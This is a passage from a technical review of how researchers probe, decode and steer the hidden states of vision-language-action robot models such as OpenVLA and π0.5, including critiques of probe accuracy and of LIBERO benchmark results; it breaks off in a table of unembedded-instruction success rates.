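# Probing, decoding and steering the internal representations of vision-language-action models

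## How a vision-language-action model turns hidden states into motion

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs motor commands for a robot. Most VLAs start as a vision-language model, a network that has learned from web data to caption pictures and answer questions about them. Engineers then train that network on demonstrations, typically recordings of a person steering a robot by remote control, in the hope that what it learned about bowls and plates on the web will carry over to handling them. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models for Embodied Manipulation* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) credits Google's RT-2 with the term and with the first use of a pretrained vision-language model in this role.

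The network's hidden states link the image to the motion. They are long vectors of numbers that each layer computes for each piece of the input. The network learns to compute them during training, and nobody chooses what each number represents. If researchers could read these vectors, an operator might learn which object the arm is heading for before it gets there, and if they could edit them, the operator might correct the motion without retraining the model. How far either is possible depends partly on how the pieces of a VLA fit together, which varies considerably between designs.

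### One control step

π0.5, for example, is a household-robot model from the company Physical Intelligence. At each control step it receives images from several cameras, an instruction, and the robot's own configuration (joint angles, gripper pose and so on). The model converts all of these inputs into tokens, the units a transformer network processes, each with its own vector. An image encoder cuts every image into square patches and computes a vector for each patch. The model splits the instruction into words and word fragments. The robot's configuration is also entered as text, after being rounded to discrete values (Black, Brown and colleagues, *π0.5*, 2025).

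The tokens then pass through 18 layers. In each layer, an operation called attention gathers information from other positions into each token's position, and the network computes further on the result. The layer then adds its output to the vector already at that position. This running sum is the residual stream, and a hidden state is its value at one layer and one position. In π0.5's backbone, the pretrained vision-language part of the model, each hidden state has 2,048 numbers. After some layers, the vector at the word "plate" may also carry the plate's location, because attention can bring that in from the image patches.

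A model's design determines which positions can attend to which others, and this limits what information the hidden state at each position can contain. Image positions can attend to the instruction in π0.5, but not in MolmoBot or MolmoAct2, two other open models that *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) compares with it. In those two models, the hidden state at an image patch is the same whatever the instruction, so a probe cannot recover the requested task from those positions.

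The model's final output is an action chunk, a short sequence of future commands that it predicts together. π0.5's chunks are 50 steps long and the robot takes 50 commands a second, so a full chunk covers one second of motion. In its full form, π0.5 first writes a subtask in plain words, such as "pick up the plate", and predicts the chunk from that subtask instead of the original request.

After the arm moves, the next image shows the result. The gripper may now block the camera, or the cup may have slid. *Helix*, a page by the humanoid-robot maker Figure about its own VLA, notes that head and torso movements change both what the robot can reach and what it can see, and that such feedback loops have historically caused instability. Editing a hidden state at one step changes how the robot moves, and so also changes the inputs to every later step.

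### From backbone to motors

The simplest design has no separate motor module. *OpenVLA* (2024) presents an open-source model with seven billion parameters that learned from 970,000 robot demonstrations and produces actions the way a language model produces text. Each action consists of seven numbers, which *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes as a change in the pose of the end-effector, the working end of the arm. OpenVLA divides each number's range, from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training data, into 256 bins. It reassigns the 256 least-used tokens in the language model's vocabulary, one to each bin. The model outputs an action as seven of these tokens in a row, and produces about six actions a second on a consumer graphics card.

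OpenVLA uses one output layer for both words and motor commands. It compares the final hidden state with the same list of vectors whether the next token is "bowl" or bin 131 of the gripper's sideways motion, so it is natural to ask which words a hidden state lies close to. A later variant, OpenVLA-OFT, replaces this shared layer with a small network that computes continuous values directly.

π0.5 is an example of the second arrangement, in which a separate action expert produces the motion. The backbone has about two billion parameters and the expert 300 million, and both have 18 layers. At every layer the expert's positions attend to the backbone's positions. Nothing flows back, since no backbone position can attend to the expert. The handoff, meaning the hidden states that the expert receives, is thus a stack of 18 layers' worth of vectors at every image, instruction and configuration token.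 Strictly, the expert reads keys and values, two sets of vectors that each layer computes from its hidden states for use in attention. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models* writes the whole arrangement as a = A(s, C₁(x), …, C_M(x); ε). Here a is the action chunk, A the action expert, x the full input, s the robot's configuration (where the expert receives it directly), Cⱼ(x) what the expert's j-th block gets from the backbone, and ε random noise.

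The noise comes from flow matching, the usual training method for action experts. Training mixes a demonstrated chunk a with a chunk of noise a₀ to get aₜ = (1 − t)·a₀ + t·a. The expert learns to predict the difference a − a₀ from the mixture, the mixing level t and the handoff. At run time, it starts from fresh noise and takes a few steps along its own predictions (ten in π0.5) to produce a clean chunk. The same hidden states can therefore yield somewhat different motions from different noise draws, so careful comparisons of edited and unedited runs use the same noise for both.

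The third arrangement, the dual-system model, addresses speed by pairing a large, slow backbone with a small, fast controller. *OpenHelix* (Cui, Ding et al., 2025) reports that the 55-billion-parameter RT-2 runs at one to three steps a second, against roughly 50 for a conventional lightweight policy (a policy maps observations to actions). In Helix, by Figure's account, a backbone of seven billion parameters updates seven to nine times a second, while a controller of 80 million parameters issues commands 200 times a second. The backbone sends the controller a single continuous vector. The controller reads the latest version whenever it needs one, so the vector is always slightly out of date, and Figure trains with a matching delay.

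Helix's controller receives the camera images as well as the vector. If a probe fails to find the cup's position in the vector, the robot may still have that information, because the controller can compute it from the images.

NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) falls between these designs. Like Helix, it pairs a slower backbone, running at 10 Hz, with a faster motor module, running at 120 Hz. But the motor module reads a full sequence of hidden states from the backbone's 12th layer and receives no images of its own. NVIDIA chose a middle layer because it gave faster inference and a higher success rate than the last one. The module generates actions in chunks of 16, using four denoising steps. Cui and colleagues do not count GR00T N1 or π0, the predecessor of π0.5, as true dual-system models because their motor modules receive no images of their own. Cui and colleagues' OpenHelix, which is not a release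 of Figure's Helix, appends one learnable token to the instruction and passes that token's output to the controller.

### Why the handoff is opaque

Helix is the clearest case. It is trained with a single regression loss that compares predicted with demonstrated actions, and the gradients pass back through the latent vector into the backbone. The loss penalises only wrong motions, so no term requires a particular coordinate to represent a mug or a particular direction to correspond to the word "left".

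The training loss does not determine the coordinate system of the latent vector z that the backbone passes to the controller. Suppose the controller begins by multiplying z by a matrix W. If the backbone instead outputs Mz, for any invertible matrix M, and the controller uses WM⁻¹, then WM⁻¹Mz = Wz, so every motor command and the loss stay the same. Two copies of the model could therefore move the robot identically without having any readable coordinate in common.

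Training is more complicated in most other VLAs. π0.5 learns from text as well as actions, so its loss adds a word-prediction term (which also covers actions in token form) to the flow-matching term. Only the word-prediction term is active for the first 280,000 training steps, and the action expert joins for the final 80,000. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a method that blocks the expert's gradients from reaching the backbone at all. The backbone learns from action tokens instead, and the expert learns to use the resulting hidden states. The reason, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), is that an untrained expert can damage what the backbone learned from the web. GR00T N1 protects part of its backbone by freezing the language layers throughout robot training.

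Some designers constrain what the backbone passes to the controller. LCB, the earliest dual-system model in Cui and colleagues' survey, pushes its latent vector towards a standard text embedding of the instruction. Cui and colleagues object that this limits the controller to cases it saw in training, which defeats the purpose of a general backbone. OpenHelix, according to Guan and colleagues, trains its backbone to reconstruct 3D positions and rotations. A few recent models are trained so that a decoder can put their latent plans into words.

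These measures make it more likely that a hidden state contains something a person would recognise, but they reveal little about where in the vector it is encoded. In π0.5, the word-prediction loss acts directly only on the top of the backbone and affects the lower layers only through the layers above them. The action expert, however, reads all 18 layers, so researchers still have to find out by experiment what information the backbone passes to it.

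### Reading, translating and writing

In the most common experiment, researchers try to predict a known quantity from the model's hidden states. They freeze the model, record hidden states h at many moments, and label each moment with a measurement, such as the height of the gripper. They then fit a linear probe, which consists of weights w and a constant b, so that w·h + b predicts the label, and test it on moments not used for fitting. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) fits one such probe for each dimension of the robot's action.

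Translating a hidden state h into words needs no label in advance. One method, unembedding, compares h with the model's vector for every word in its vocabulary and lists the nearest words. Other methods train a second network to describe h in sentences.

Writing means changing h while the model runs. Researchers can add a chosen direction (h + αv, where α sets the strength), delete one, or replace h with the hidden state from another run, which is called activation patching. They judge success by whether the robot's motion changes. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) argues that robots need stricter definitions of both reading and writing. By its definition, a good probe predicts a physical quantity's value after a candidate sequence of actions, whereas most existing probes recover only the present value. Steering must also produce the desired change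 in the physical state.

A policy may not use all the information in its hidden states. A probe trained to name the colour of the tablecloth would probably succeed, since the image contains it, yet the arm might move the same way over any cloth. Language model researchers have long made this point about probes, and *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) repeats it for story generation. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) applies it to vision-language models, where a probe may exploit information that the model itself fails to use successfully. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) provides direct evidence of this gap in VLAs, concluding that default behaviour does not fully reflect the information in the residual stream. It argues that a change of wording can alter the internal computation even in a model whose behaviour largely persists when the instruction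 is removed.

The standard remedy is to edit the hidden state after probing it and check whether the actions change. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* does this by removing from h the component along the probe's direction. If the actions change, the policy depended on something along that direction. A null result is harder to interpret, because the network may also hold the same information elsewhere. An edit can also push h to values it never takes in normal operation, so even a large change in the actions may reveal little about how the policy normally works.

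### The LIBERO suites

Most of these experiments take place in LIBERO, a simulated tabletop with a robot arm. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built it to study how a robot keeps learning new tasks without losing old ones. VLA researchers then adopted it as their common yardstick. Each task comes with 50 human demonstrations, and the simulator judges success by checking a logical condition such as On(bowl, plate). It also holds the exact position of every object at every moment, which gives probes their labels for free. Four suites of ten tasks each recur in the literature:

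- Spatial: the robot always puts a bowl on a plate, but there are two identical bowls and the instruction picks one out by its location.
- Object: the robot picks up and places a different object in each task.
- Goal: the objects and their arrangement stay fixed, and only the requested outcome changes.
- Long: each task takes a longer sequence of movements.

LIBERO's test scenes differ from its training scenes only by tiny shifts in object position, so high scores can hide failures. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that policies with success rates above 90% kept grasping at the usual spot after the target was removed, and that larger position changes brought most scores close to zero. They concluded that the models had memorised action sequences. They also reported that nonsense instructions left the trajectories almost unchanged.

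That last finding may be the result of a software fault. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) found, in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, that the released LIBERO-PRO code took the instruction from the file name. In the benchmark's tests with changed instructions, the policy therefore received the original wording, while the simulator scored it on the new task. If the nonsense strings went through the same code, the unchanged trajectories are not evidence that the policy ignores instructions. The fault does not affect the results with moved objects. Chen and colleagues fixed it and reran the official π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7 policies, with 500 attempts per condition.

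| Suite | π0.5: original | π0.5: positions swapped | π0.5: new task | GR00T-N1.7: original | GR00T-N1.7: positions swapped | GR00T-N1.7: new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.4% | 46.6% | 53.0% | 93.6% | 1.2% | 51.4% |
| Object | 98.6% | 18.2% | 11.0% | 95.6% | 0.0% | 9.0% |
| Goal | 96.4% | 34.2% | 21.2% | 94.2% | 2.2% | 10.0% |
| Long | 91.8% | 9.4% | 17.0% | 89.0% | 0.2% | 10.2% |

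The new tasks are feasible. A scripted controller with access to the true object positions completed 90 of 100 attempts at the changed Object tasks, compared with 11% for π0.5. Rewording alone lowered π0.5's success rate by less than two points on any suite.

Chen and colleagues trace the failures to the training data. In LIBERO, the instruction alone leaves almost no uncertainty about which task the robot faces, and outside the Goal suite the same is true of the scene. Every demonstration of a task also follows much the same path. Predicting the average of a − a₀ given the scene and the instruction minimizes the flow-matching loss, and if the instruction already determines the path, ignoring the scene hardly changes that average. A policy can therefore fit the demonstrations about as well by recalling a familiar path from the instruction as by working out where the bowl is. When Chen and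 colleagues added demonstrations in which the same instruction requires different movements in different scenes, and trained on the matched pairs together, π0.5's average success with swapped positions rose from 36% to 59%.

π0.5 does more than replay memorised motions, though. Chen and colleagues labelled 381 of its attempts (rollouts) at altered tasks by what the arm did. It followed a familiar behaviour or a hybrid of several in 69%, and did what the change required or came close in 27%. Its behaviour broke down in only 4%. In nine of these tests, the experimenters swapped two objects and then shifted the one now in the target's old place. The arm tracked the shifted object all nine times, so it was using its cameras to guide its reach, even though it went for the wrong object.

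A probe that recovers the task from π0.5's hidden states in the Object suite may be decoding the instruction, the scene layout or the chosen movement, because the three almost always correspond in the original scenes. The Goal suite rules out scene layout, since its ten tasks share a scene. Only altered scenes or mismatched instructions can separate the instruction from the movement.

Fixed layouts can also make the results of writing experiments misleading. *RageVLA* (2026) tests a policy that receives both images and an explicit list of detected objects and their positions. On the original Object layouts, it succeeds 96.5% of the time with or without the list. But giving each object in the list its neighbour's position, while leaving the images unchanged, reduces success to 21.5%, which shows that the policy follows the list closely when it is present. The policy's training included runs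 with the list masked out, so it could succeed on a familiar layout without the list.

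## Reading objects, relations and state changes with linear probes

Conventional robot planners reason over true-or-false statements such as on(bowl, plate). OpenVLA does not compute such statements, but its hidden states may contain the information needed to determine whether they are true. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with linear probes. The probes' accuracies were high, but they need careful interpretation.

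### The procedure

For each saved hidden state h, a short program uses the simulator's object positions to determine which statements are true in that frame. All frames from an episode then go into either the training set or the test set. Neighbouring frames look almost identical, so splitting individual frames at random could let a probe score well just because some test frames nearly duplicate its training frames.

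For true-or-false labels, the probe computes ŷ = σ(Wh + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). W has one row of weights for each statement, and σ turns each row's score into a probability. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the cross-entropy, −[y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)], averaged over frames and statements. This loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If a statement is true (y = 1), a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a prediction of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

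Experimenters use a linear probe because they want to find information already in the hidden state, not compute it with the probe. A large network trained on h might itself compute that the bowl is on the plate, while a linear probe can only weight the coordinates of h and add them up. But a linear probe still has thousands of weights per statement, which is enough to pick up accidental correlations in a small dataset.

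### Symbolic states in OpenVLA

Lu and colleagues used a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO's Spatial suite. Its language model has 32 layers, which gives 33 hidden states when the input embeddings are included, each with 4,096 numbers. For each hidden state, they trained one probe to predict the state of the objects and another to predict the state of the action, for a total of 66 probes.

The object state consists of 224 atoms. An atom is a predicate applied to particular objects, such as left-of(bowl_1, plate_1). The predicates cover spatial relations (behind, in front of, left of, right of, on, inside, on the table), whether a container is open and whether the stove is on. The action state has 12 atoms, which use the predicates grasped and should-move-towards. For example, when the task is to put a bowl on a plate, on-table(bowl_1) and should-move-towards(bowl_1) are true at the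 start of the episode. When the gripper closes, grasped(bowl_1) becomes true and should-move-towards switches from the bowl to the plate. At the end, on(bowl_1, plate_1) becomes true.

For each of the ten tasks, Lu and colleagues ran OpenVLA until they had five successful episodes. They discarded atoms that were true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of the training frames, which removed the on-table and turned-on predicates entirely. Then they averaged the accuracy over the remaining atoms of each predicate.

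Probe accuracy was above 0.90 at most layers for both object and action states. Only the probes on layer 0, the input embeddings, did much worse. The team had predicted that object states would be easiest to read in early layers and action states in later ones, but found no such pattern. They attribute this to the data, in which every object except the two bowls has the same place in all ten tasks and the robot always carries a bowl to the plate. Most relations therefore hardly vary, and the probing task may have been too easy at every layer for a difference to show.

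They also connected the probes to DIARC, a symbolic architecture that stores explicit facts and uses rules to reason over them. The user picks a command in DIARC, which passes it to OpenVLA. At every step, a server feeds the hidden states from the best object layer and the best action layer to the two probes, and DIARC adds their outputs to its belief store. An operator sees the facts change beside the camera image, at 5 to 10 frames a second. In principle, DIARC could detect a contradiction, such as a bowl being both on the plate and inside a drawer, but they leave having it intervene to future work.

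I would not expect much of this monitor yet.

The probes learned only from successful episodes, but an operator most needs a monitor when something goes wrong. They also learned to match the simulator's true state, so if DIARC wrongly reports that the gripper holds the bowl, the policy may have represented the scene incorrectly, or the probe may have decoded that representation incorrectly.

### What an accuracy above 90% can hide

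A probe that ignores the hidden state and always answers no is 95% accurate for an atom that is true in 5% of frames, and 98% accurate for one that is true in 2%. Both atoms would pass the 1% filter. Lu and colleagues did not balance the classes, reasoning that the filter had already removed the most extreme cases. It had, but probes could still average above 0.90 on the remaining atoms while using little information from OpenVLA's hidden states.

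The weak result at layer 0 is some evidence that base rates don't fully explain the results. All 33 layers share the same labels and so the same base rates, and a probe on any layer could match the base rate by ignoring h. If probes on later layers clearly beat the one on layer 0, those layers probably contain information beyond the base rates, but we can't tell how much without the base rate of each atom.

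Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the accuracy on the true frames and the accuracy on the false ones. A probe that always predicts false therefore scores (0% + 100%)/2 = 50%. A probe that finds 30 of the 50 true frames and raises 20 false alarms has a plain accuracy of 96%, only one point higher than the always-false probe, but its balanced accuracy is about 79%.

Balancing does not help if the probe can find the right answer by a shortcut. In the Spatial suite, a probe that can tell which of the ten tasks is running can infer nearly every starting relation without using the current image. Splitting by episode does not prevent this, because episodes of the same task can appear in both the training and test sets. The other suites allow similar shortcuts. *ManipScope* (2026) reports that the target in LIBERO's Object suite occupies one of only two positions across all ten tasks,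 with starting positions drawn from a 5 cm by 5 cm square. A probe can therefore infer an object's rough position from its name alone. The remedy is to test the probe on scenes where the objects have been moved.

Two further controls test where the information comes from. One trains the same probe on shuffled labels, which should bring its test score down to chance. The other trains it on raw image features or on an untrained copy of the network. *RigidBench* (2026) applied both to a video-generation model, scoring position probes by R², the share of a quantity's variance that the probe predicts (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the mean). Shuffled labels gave an R² close to zero, but an untrained network gave 0.39 with a linear probe and 0.77 with a small nonlinear one, so much of the position information was already in the input.

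*CoLA* (2026) trains VLAs on separate robot arms to exchange messages, and compares what a probe can decode from those messages with what it can decode from an untrained control. When one arm held a box, the probe recovered its pose almost perfectly from the message, but it did just as well on the untrained control, so the high score can't be attributed to training. When the task was to pass on the colour of a hidden box, the probe decoded the colour well above chance from the trained message but not from the untrained control.

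In *STAGE*, Jin, Liang and Shen (2026) ran a fuller set of controls on OpenVLA itself. They kept the image fixed, changed the object named in the instruction, and trained a probe to identify the requested object. The probe was right every time at layer 8, layer 16 and the last layer, and also when the image was removed. Without the instruction, it was right half the time, as expected when two instructions share an image. The perfect score therefore shows only that the hidden states retain the prompt.

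A second test left out the name and used phrases like "the object to the right of the black bowl". The probe recovered the change of target in all 180 test pairs, against 59% from language alone and 66% with shuffled images, so the hidden states must combine the words with the scene. Yet the change of target had almost no effect on OpenVLA's next movement. The predicted action changed by more than a threshold in only 9% of the pairs, and the threshold was set so that 5% of mere rewordings would pass it too. In some other VLAs, a probe can also identify the prompt over 99% of the time without the prompt affecting behaviour.

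### Probing for change, and the phrase "world model"

In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) probed for what happens next, because they thought that decoding the present scene would prove little when the model receives a picture of it. They averaged the embeddings of all image patches at time t into one vector, eₜ. The probe had to predict the change, Δe = eₜ₊ₖ − eₜ, for k = 1, 3, 10 and 30 steps from the hidden states at time t, averaged in the same way. Predicting the future embedding itself would have been too easy, because it is nearly the same as the present one.

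The data were 400 episodes, 100 from each LIBERO suite, with 66,931 steps in total. At layers 7, 15, 22 and 30 they fitted linear probes, with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, and nonlinear probes with two layers. The best test R² in each case was:

| Suite | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 10 | K = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Object | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
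| Goal | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Long | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.52 |

The scores rise with K because noise dominates the change over a single step. Linear probes had a higher R² than nonlinear ones in 42 of 48 comparisons, and 13 of those differences were significant at the 95% level. The nonlinear probes were never significantly better. However, with only 400 episodes, the larger probes may have had too little data.

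A baseline probe sees only the embedding eₜ. If it did as well as the probes with access to hidden states, OpenVLA's layers would add nothing to the prediction. The hidden-state probes did better in every suite and at every K. In an early checkpoint, v01, the baseline sometimes did better, and Molinari and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with training. The advantage over the baseline was smaller in versions fine-tuned on LIBERO than in the general OpenVLA model. This counts somewhat against the idea that the policy relies on such predictions, since fine-tuning adapts it to these tasks.

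The baseline is also weaker than it looks because averaging the patches discards much of the information about where things are. OpenVLA's layers can mix location into every patch vector before the averaging, so probes on its hidden states might score higher because those states preserve the present scene better, even if they encode nothing about the future. A probe on unaveraged patches would be a fairer baseline. A smaller concern is that the data split is chronological, which does not guarantee that every test frame comes from an unseen episode.

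These results do not necessarily amount to a world model. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* defines a world model as one that predicts how the environment changes as an agent acts, and a forward dynamics model as one that predicts the next observation from the current one and an action. Molinari and colleagues' probe receives no action, and each recorded state has only one continuation, so the probe can succeed by learning which changes usually follow which kinds of scene.

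OpenVLA's design makes it even harder to conclude that the model has a world model. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) note in *VLA-Trace* that its image patches come before the prompt and that tokens in its language model cannot attend to later ones, so no patch can receive information from the instruction or the action tokens that follow. The vectors that Molinari and colleagues averaged therefore cannot contain the action OpenVLA chose in response to the instruction. These vectors support the claim that OpenVLA's layers hold information about likely changes of scene, which is a weaker claim than that it has a world model.

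A better test varies the action while holding the state fixed. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* develops a theory of linear probing under robot dynamics and reports such a test on OpenVLA-OFT, using a task with two mugs. From each of 404 states, the researchers executed 32 different action chunks and recorded where the mugs went. Their probe took the hidden state and a summary of the action chunk as input.

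On unseen episodes, a probe using only the hidden state predicted the two mugs' heights after the action chunk with R² values of 0.64 and 0.62. Adding the chunk as an input raised these to 0.95 and 0.96. For the mugs' displacement, a probe in which each chunk had the same effect in every state reached an R² of 0.80 to 0.95. Letting the effect depend on the hidden state raised this range to 0.90 to 0.98.

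The paper concludes that the representation encodes what an action will do to the objects, but the probe may have learned to predict this itself. An upward movement lifts the mug only if the gripper is holding it. If the hidden state encodes the grip, the probe can learn the rest from the thousands of executed chunks, and the physics is then in the probe's weights. OpenVLA-OFT clearly encodes the facts about the present that a forward dynamics model would need, but this experiment doesn't show whether it computes the consequences of an action before choosing one.

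### Newer models and altered scenes

None of the 2026 studies discussed here retests Lu and colleagues' predicates with balanced scores. Together, they suggest that high scores stay high for the robot's own pose, mostly stay high for object positions when the probe is refitted to the new scenes, and fall for the physical properties of unfamiliar objects.

The robot's pose is relatively easy to decode. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) probed π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 on simulated and real data, and OpenVLA on real data. R² was between 0.81 and 1.00 for the gripper's position and between 0.53 and 0.99 for its orientation, with lower scores for the actions. Some of these models receive the robot's configuration as an input, so it is unsurprising that probes can recover it.

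Object positions are more informative. In the two-mug experiment, which used 788 states from 50 layouts, the probe for the current scene recovered most mug coordinates with an R² between 0.78 and 0.97, but one had an R² of 0.58. *ProbeAct* (2026), which uses position probes to help a robot recover from failures, compared layers and ways of summarising the image tokens. A 4 × 4 grid that preserved the layout worked better than a plain average at every layer, and the position signal peaked in the shallow-to-middle layers and then faded. Lu and colleagues had predicted roughly this pattern across layers for object states, but their yes-or-no accuracies were nearly all close to the maximum and may have been too coarse to reveal it.

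The hardest test of position probes comes from *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2026). Ruiz and colleagues trained π0 on LIBERO tasks one after another, replaying some data from earlier tasks, and evaluated it on LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera angle, lighting, background, object layout, starting pose and instruction wording, and adds sensor noise. Probes fitted on the standard scenes failed on the altered ones. For the position of the handled object, the median R² was −1.32 in the backbone and −3.33 in the action expert. A negative R² means the probe did worse than always guessing the mean position. When Ruiz and colleagues fitted new probes on the altered scenes, performance recovered in most cases, though generally not fully.

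They infer that the information is still present but encoded differently, so a probe trained on familiar scenes no longer works. That may be right, but the old probes may instead have learned the wrong thing. Each was fitted to a single task, in which the object starts in nearly the same place every time and moves with the gripper once grasped, so a probe could score well by tracking the gripper until the scene changed. Training a single probe across many layouts would help distinguish these explanations. In either case, a monitor calibrated on standard LIBERO scenes could not be trusted after someone moved the camera.

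*Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, 2026) tested probes on objects absent from the probes' training data, using seven VLAs and two collections of real-robot recordings. Averaged over the models, probes on the hidden states at the object's name identified which of two objects is heavier or more fragile with a balanced accuracy only 0.19 above the 0.5 expected by chance. They did better on an object's category (0.41 above chance) and material (0.37 above), where chance depends on the number of classes.

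Xu also probed the vision-language models from which these VLAs were built. Robot training had lowered probe scores at the object's name for 11 of the 12 properties tested, with fragility down by 0.10 and mass by 0.08. In the hidden states for the camera image, the score for mass rose by 0.08. Xu used a language model's judgments as labels. These agreed with measured masses about 84% of the time, so label noise may explain part of the low scores on mass.

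Xu also tested whether the policies use what they encode about mass. Six VLAs fine-tuned on LIBERO handled containers made up to 25 times heavier. Either the instruction ("the full carton of milk") or visible coffee or soup signalled the change. People lift heavier objects more slowly, but most of the policies' lifting commands changed no more than they normally vary between runs. SmolVLA slowed down for "full", but just as much for "empty". π0-FAST and VLA-JEPA lifted the visibly full containers faster. Little in the fine-tuning data would have taught the policies to slow down for full containers, because all LIBERO objects have the same density by default, so an object's weight depended only on its size.

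## Translating hidden states into words

Xu chose to probe for mass and fragility. Those probes would have missed a difference between hesitant and confident reaches, if the hidden states encoded one, but translating the states into words might have revealed it. Some researchers attempt this translation by unembedding a model's internal vectors. Others train the hidden states so that a language model can turn them into sentences.

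### Reading vectors through the vocabulary

Researchers unembed a hidden state h by giving each vocabulary entry j the score h·uⱼ, where uⱼ is the entry's stored vector. The output layer scores the final hidden state the same way to pick the next word. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods for language models, describes the best-known version, the logit lens, and its main limitation, the assumption that intermediate states share a coordinate system with the output vocabulary. This assumption is plausible because the intermediate and final states are values of the same running sum, the residual stream, but no training loss enforces a shared coordinate system.

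Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, used the same comparison to read a VLA's weights. Besides attention, each transformer layer has a feed-forward block, which processes every position separately. From its input x the block computes m numbers, f₁(x) to fₘ(x), the activations of its m neurons. It then multiplies them by a fixed matrix W that has one row per neuron. With wᵢ for the i-th row, the output is a weighted sum:

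FFN(x) = f(x)ᵀW = f₁(x)·w₁ + f₂(x)·w₂ + … + fₘ(x)·wₘ

The input determines how much of each row the block adds, but the rows, which Häon and colleagues call value vectors, are fixed. The block adds the sum to the residual stream, so neuron i adds fᵢ(x)·(wᵢ·uⱼ) to the score of word j, if we ignore later layers and the rescaling before the output. When its activation is positive, the neuron most strongly promotes the words with the largest wᵢ·uⱼ, and anyone with the weights can list these words without robot data.

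Some of the lists are easy to interpret. The list for one value vector in layer 15 of π0 has "tough", "strength" and "toughest" near the top, and the list for one in layer 18 has Spanish given names. In PaliGemma, the vision-language model that π0 started from, the list for a layer-14 vector has "mouse" and "keyboard" together with "clavier", the French for keyboard, so the grouping can't come from spelling alone.

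The lists are less informative about direction. Each activation in these models is a product of two terms, one of which can be negative, and when it is, the neuron suppresses its top words. Some lists also mix opposites. One of the vectors Häon and colleagues chose for "low" also has "medium" and "high" among its top ten words, so it probably relates to level in general.

### What robot training leaves of the words

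Häon and colleagues tested whether these groupings persist when a model learns to output only actions. They randomly selected ten value vectors from each of the 18 layers of PaliGemma and π0, and counted a vector as patterned if at least 4 of its top 30 words followed a common pattern. They counted patterns of meaning separately from shallow ones, such as words with the same first three letters. The two models had similar proportions of vectors with each kind of pattern.

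The threshold of four words in 30 is easy to meet. The vocabulary has separate entries for "low", "Low" and "LOW", whose vectors are probably close together, so a random direction might pass if it happened to point towards one of them. Häon and colleagues give no pass rate for random directions. The comparison between the models is more informative than either pass rate because it uses the same test for both, although 180 vectors per model are too few to reveal a small loss.

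Häon and colleagues also counted action tokens, the vocabulary entries that stand for motor commands, among each value vector's top 100 entries. Action tokens were most common in the last layer, but made up at least a few percent of the entries in every layer. In OpenVLA, this is well above the 0.8% expected by chance, since 256 of its 32,000 vocabulary entries are action tokens. They estimate that robot training repurposed fewer than 25% of the feed-forward neurons to predict actions. They conclude that the models do not switch from processing the task in early layers to processing control in later ones. Lu and colleagues' results give this limited support, since their probes could decode action states about as well from early layers as from late ones.

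Häon and colleagues compared π0-FAST, the variant of π0 that writes its actions as tokens, with a copy fine-tuned on DROID, a large collection of real-robot recordings. They tested whether each token had become more or less frequent among the value vectors' top 100 tokens. Nearly all of the most significant changes were in action tokens, which were spread fairly evenly in the original model but unevenly in the fine-tuned one. The 200 most common tokens in DROID's instructions became 1.2 times as frequent on average, with a mean z-score of 1.0. A change of that size in a single token could easily be chance, but most of the 200 became more frequent.

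These counts provide little evidence about a handoff. The paper labels the model π0 in its layer-by-layer counts, but the action tokens in its word lists suggest that this model was also π0-FAST. In both π0-FAST and OpenVLA, words and actions share an output layer, so robot training directly encourages the model to mix them. An action expert has no vocabulary to compare its vectors with. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) argues that the logit lens does not transfer to VLAs, because their actions belong to a control space and not to the language vocabulary. That seems right for the motor side of the model but too strong for the backbone, where Häon and colleagues still found many of the pretrained groupings.

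A neuron's word list describes what the neuron can add to the residual stream, but not whether the robot's motion depends on it. Häon and colleagues tested this by activating neurons whose top words concern speed or height. Doing so changed the robot's motion in some trials.

### Instructions that work but cannot be read

*VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (Li, 2025) unembeds hidden states from the original π0, which has an action expert. The hidden states at the instruction's positions are part of what the model passes to that expert, so the experiment bears directly on the expert's input.

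Li ran π0 on 20 demonstrations of each task and recorded the hidden states at the instruction's tokens, layer by layer. Li averaged these over all time steps and demonstrations to get one vector per layer and token position, then replaced each vector with the vocabulary entry closest to it by cosine similarity. The resulting tokens form a new instruction of the same length, which π0 can receive as ordinary text. If the translation preserves the information π0 uses to do the task, the robot should still succeed.

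| Instruction given to π0 | Object | Goal | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Blank spaces | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Unembedded from layer 1 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Unembedded from layer 2 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.85 |
| Unembedded from layer 3 | 0.56 | not reported | 0.68 |

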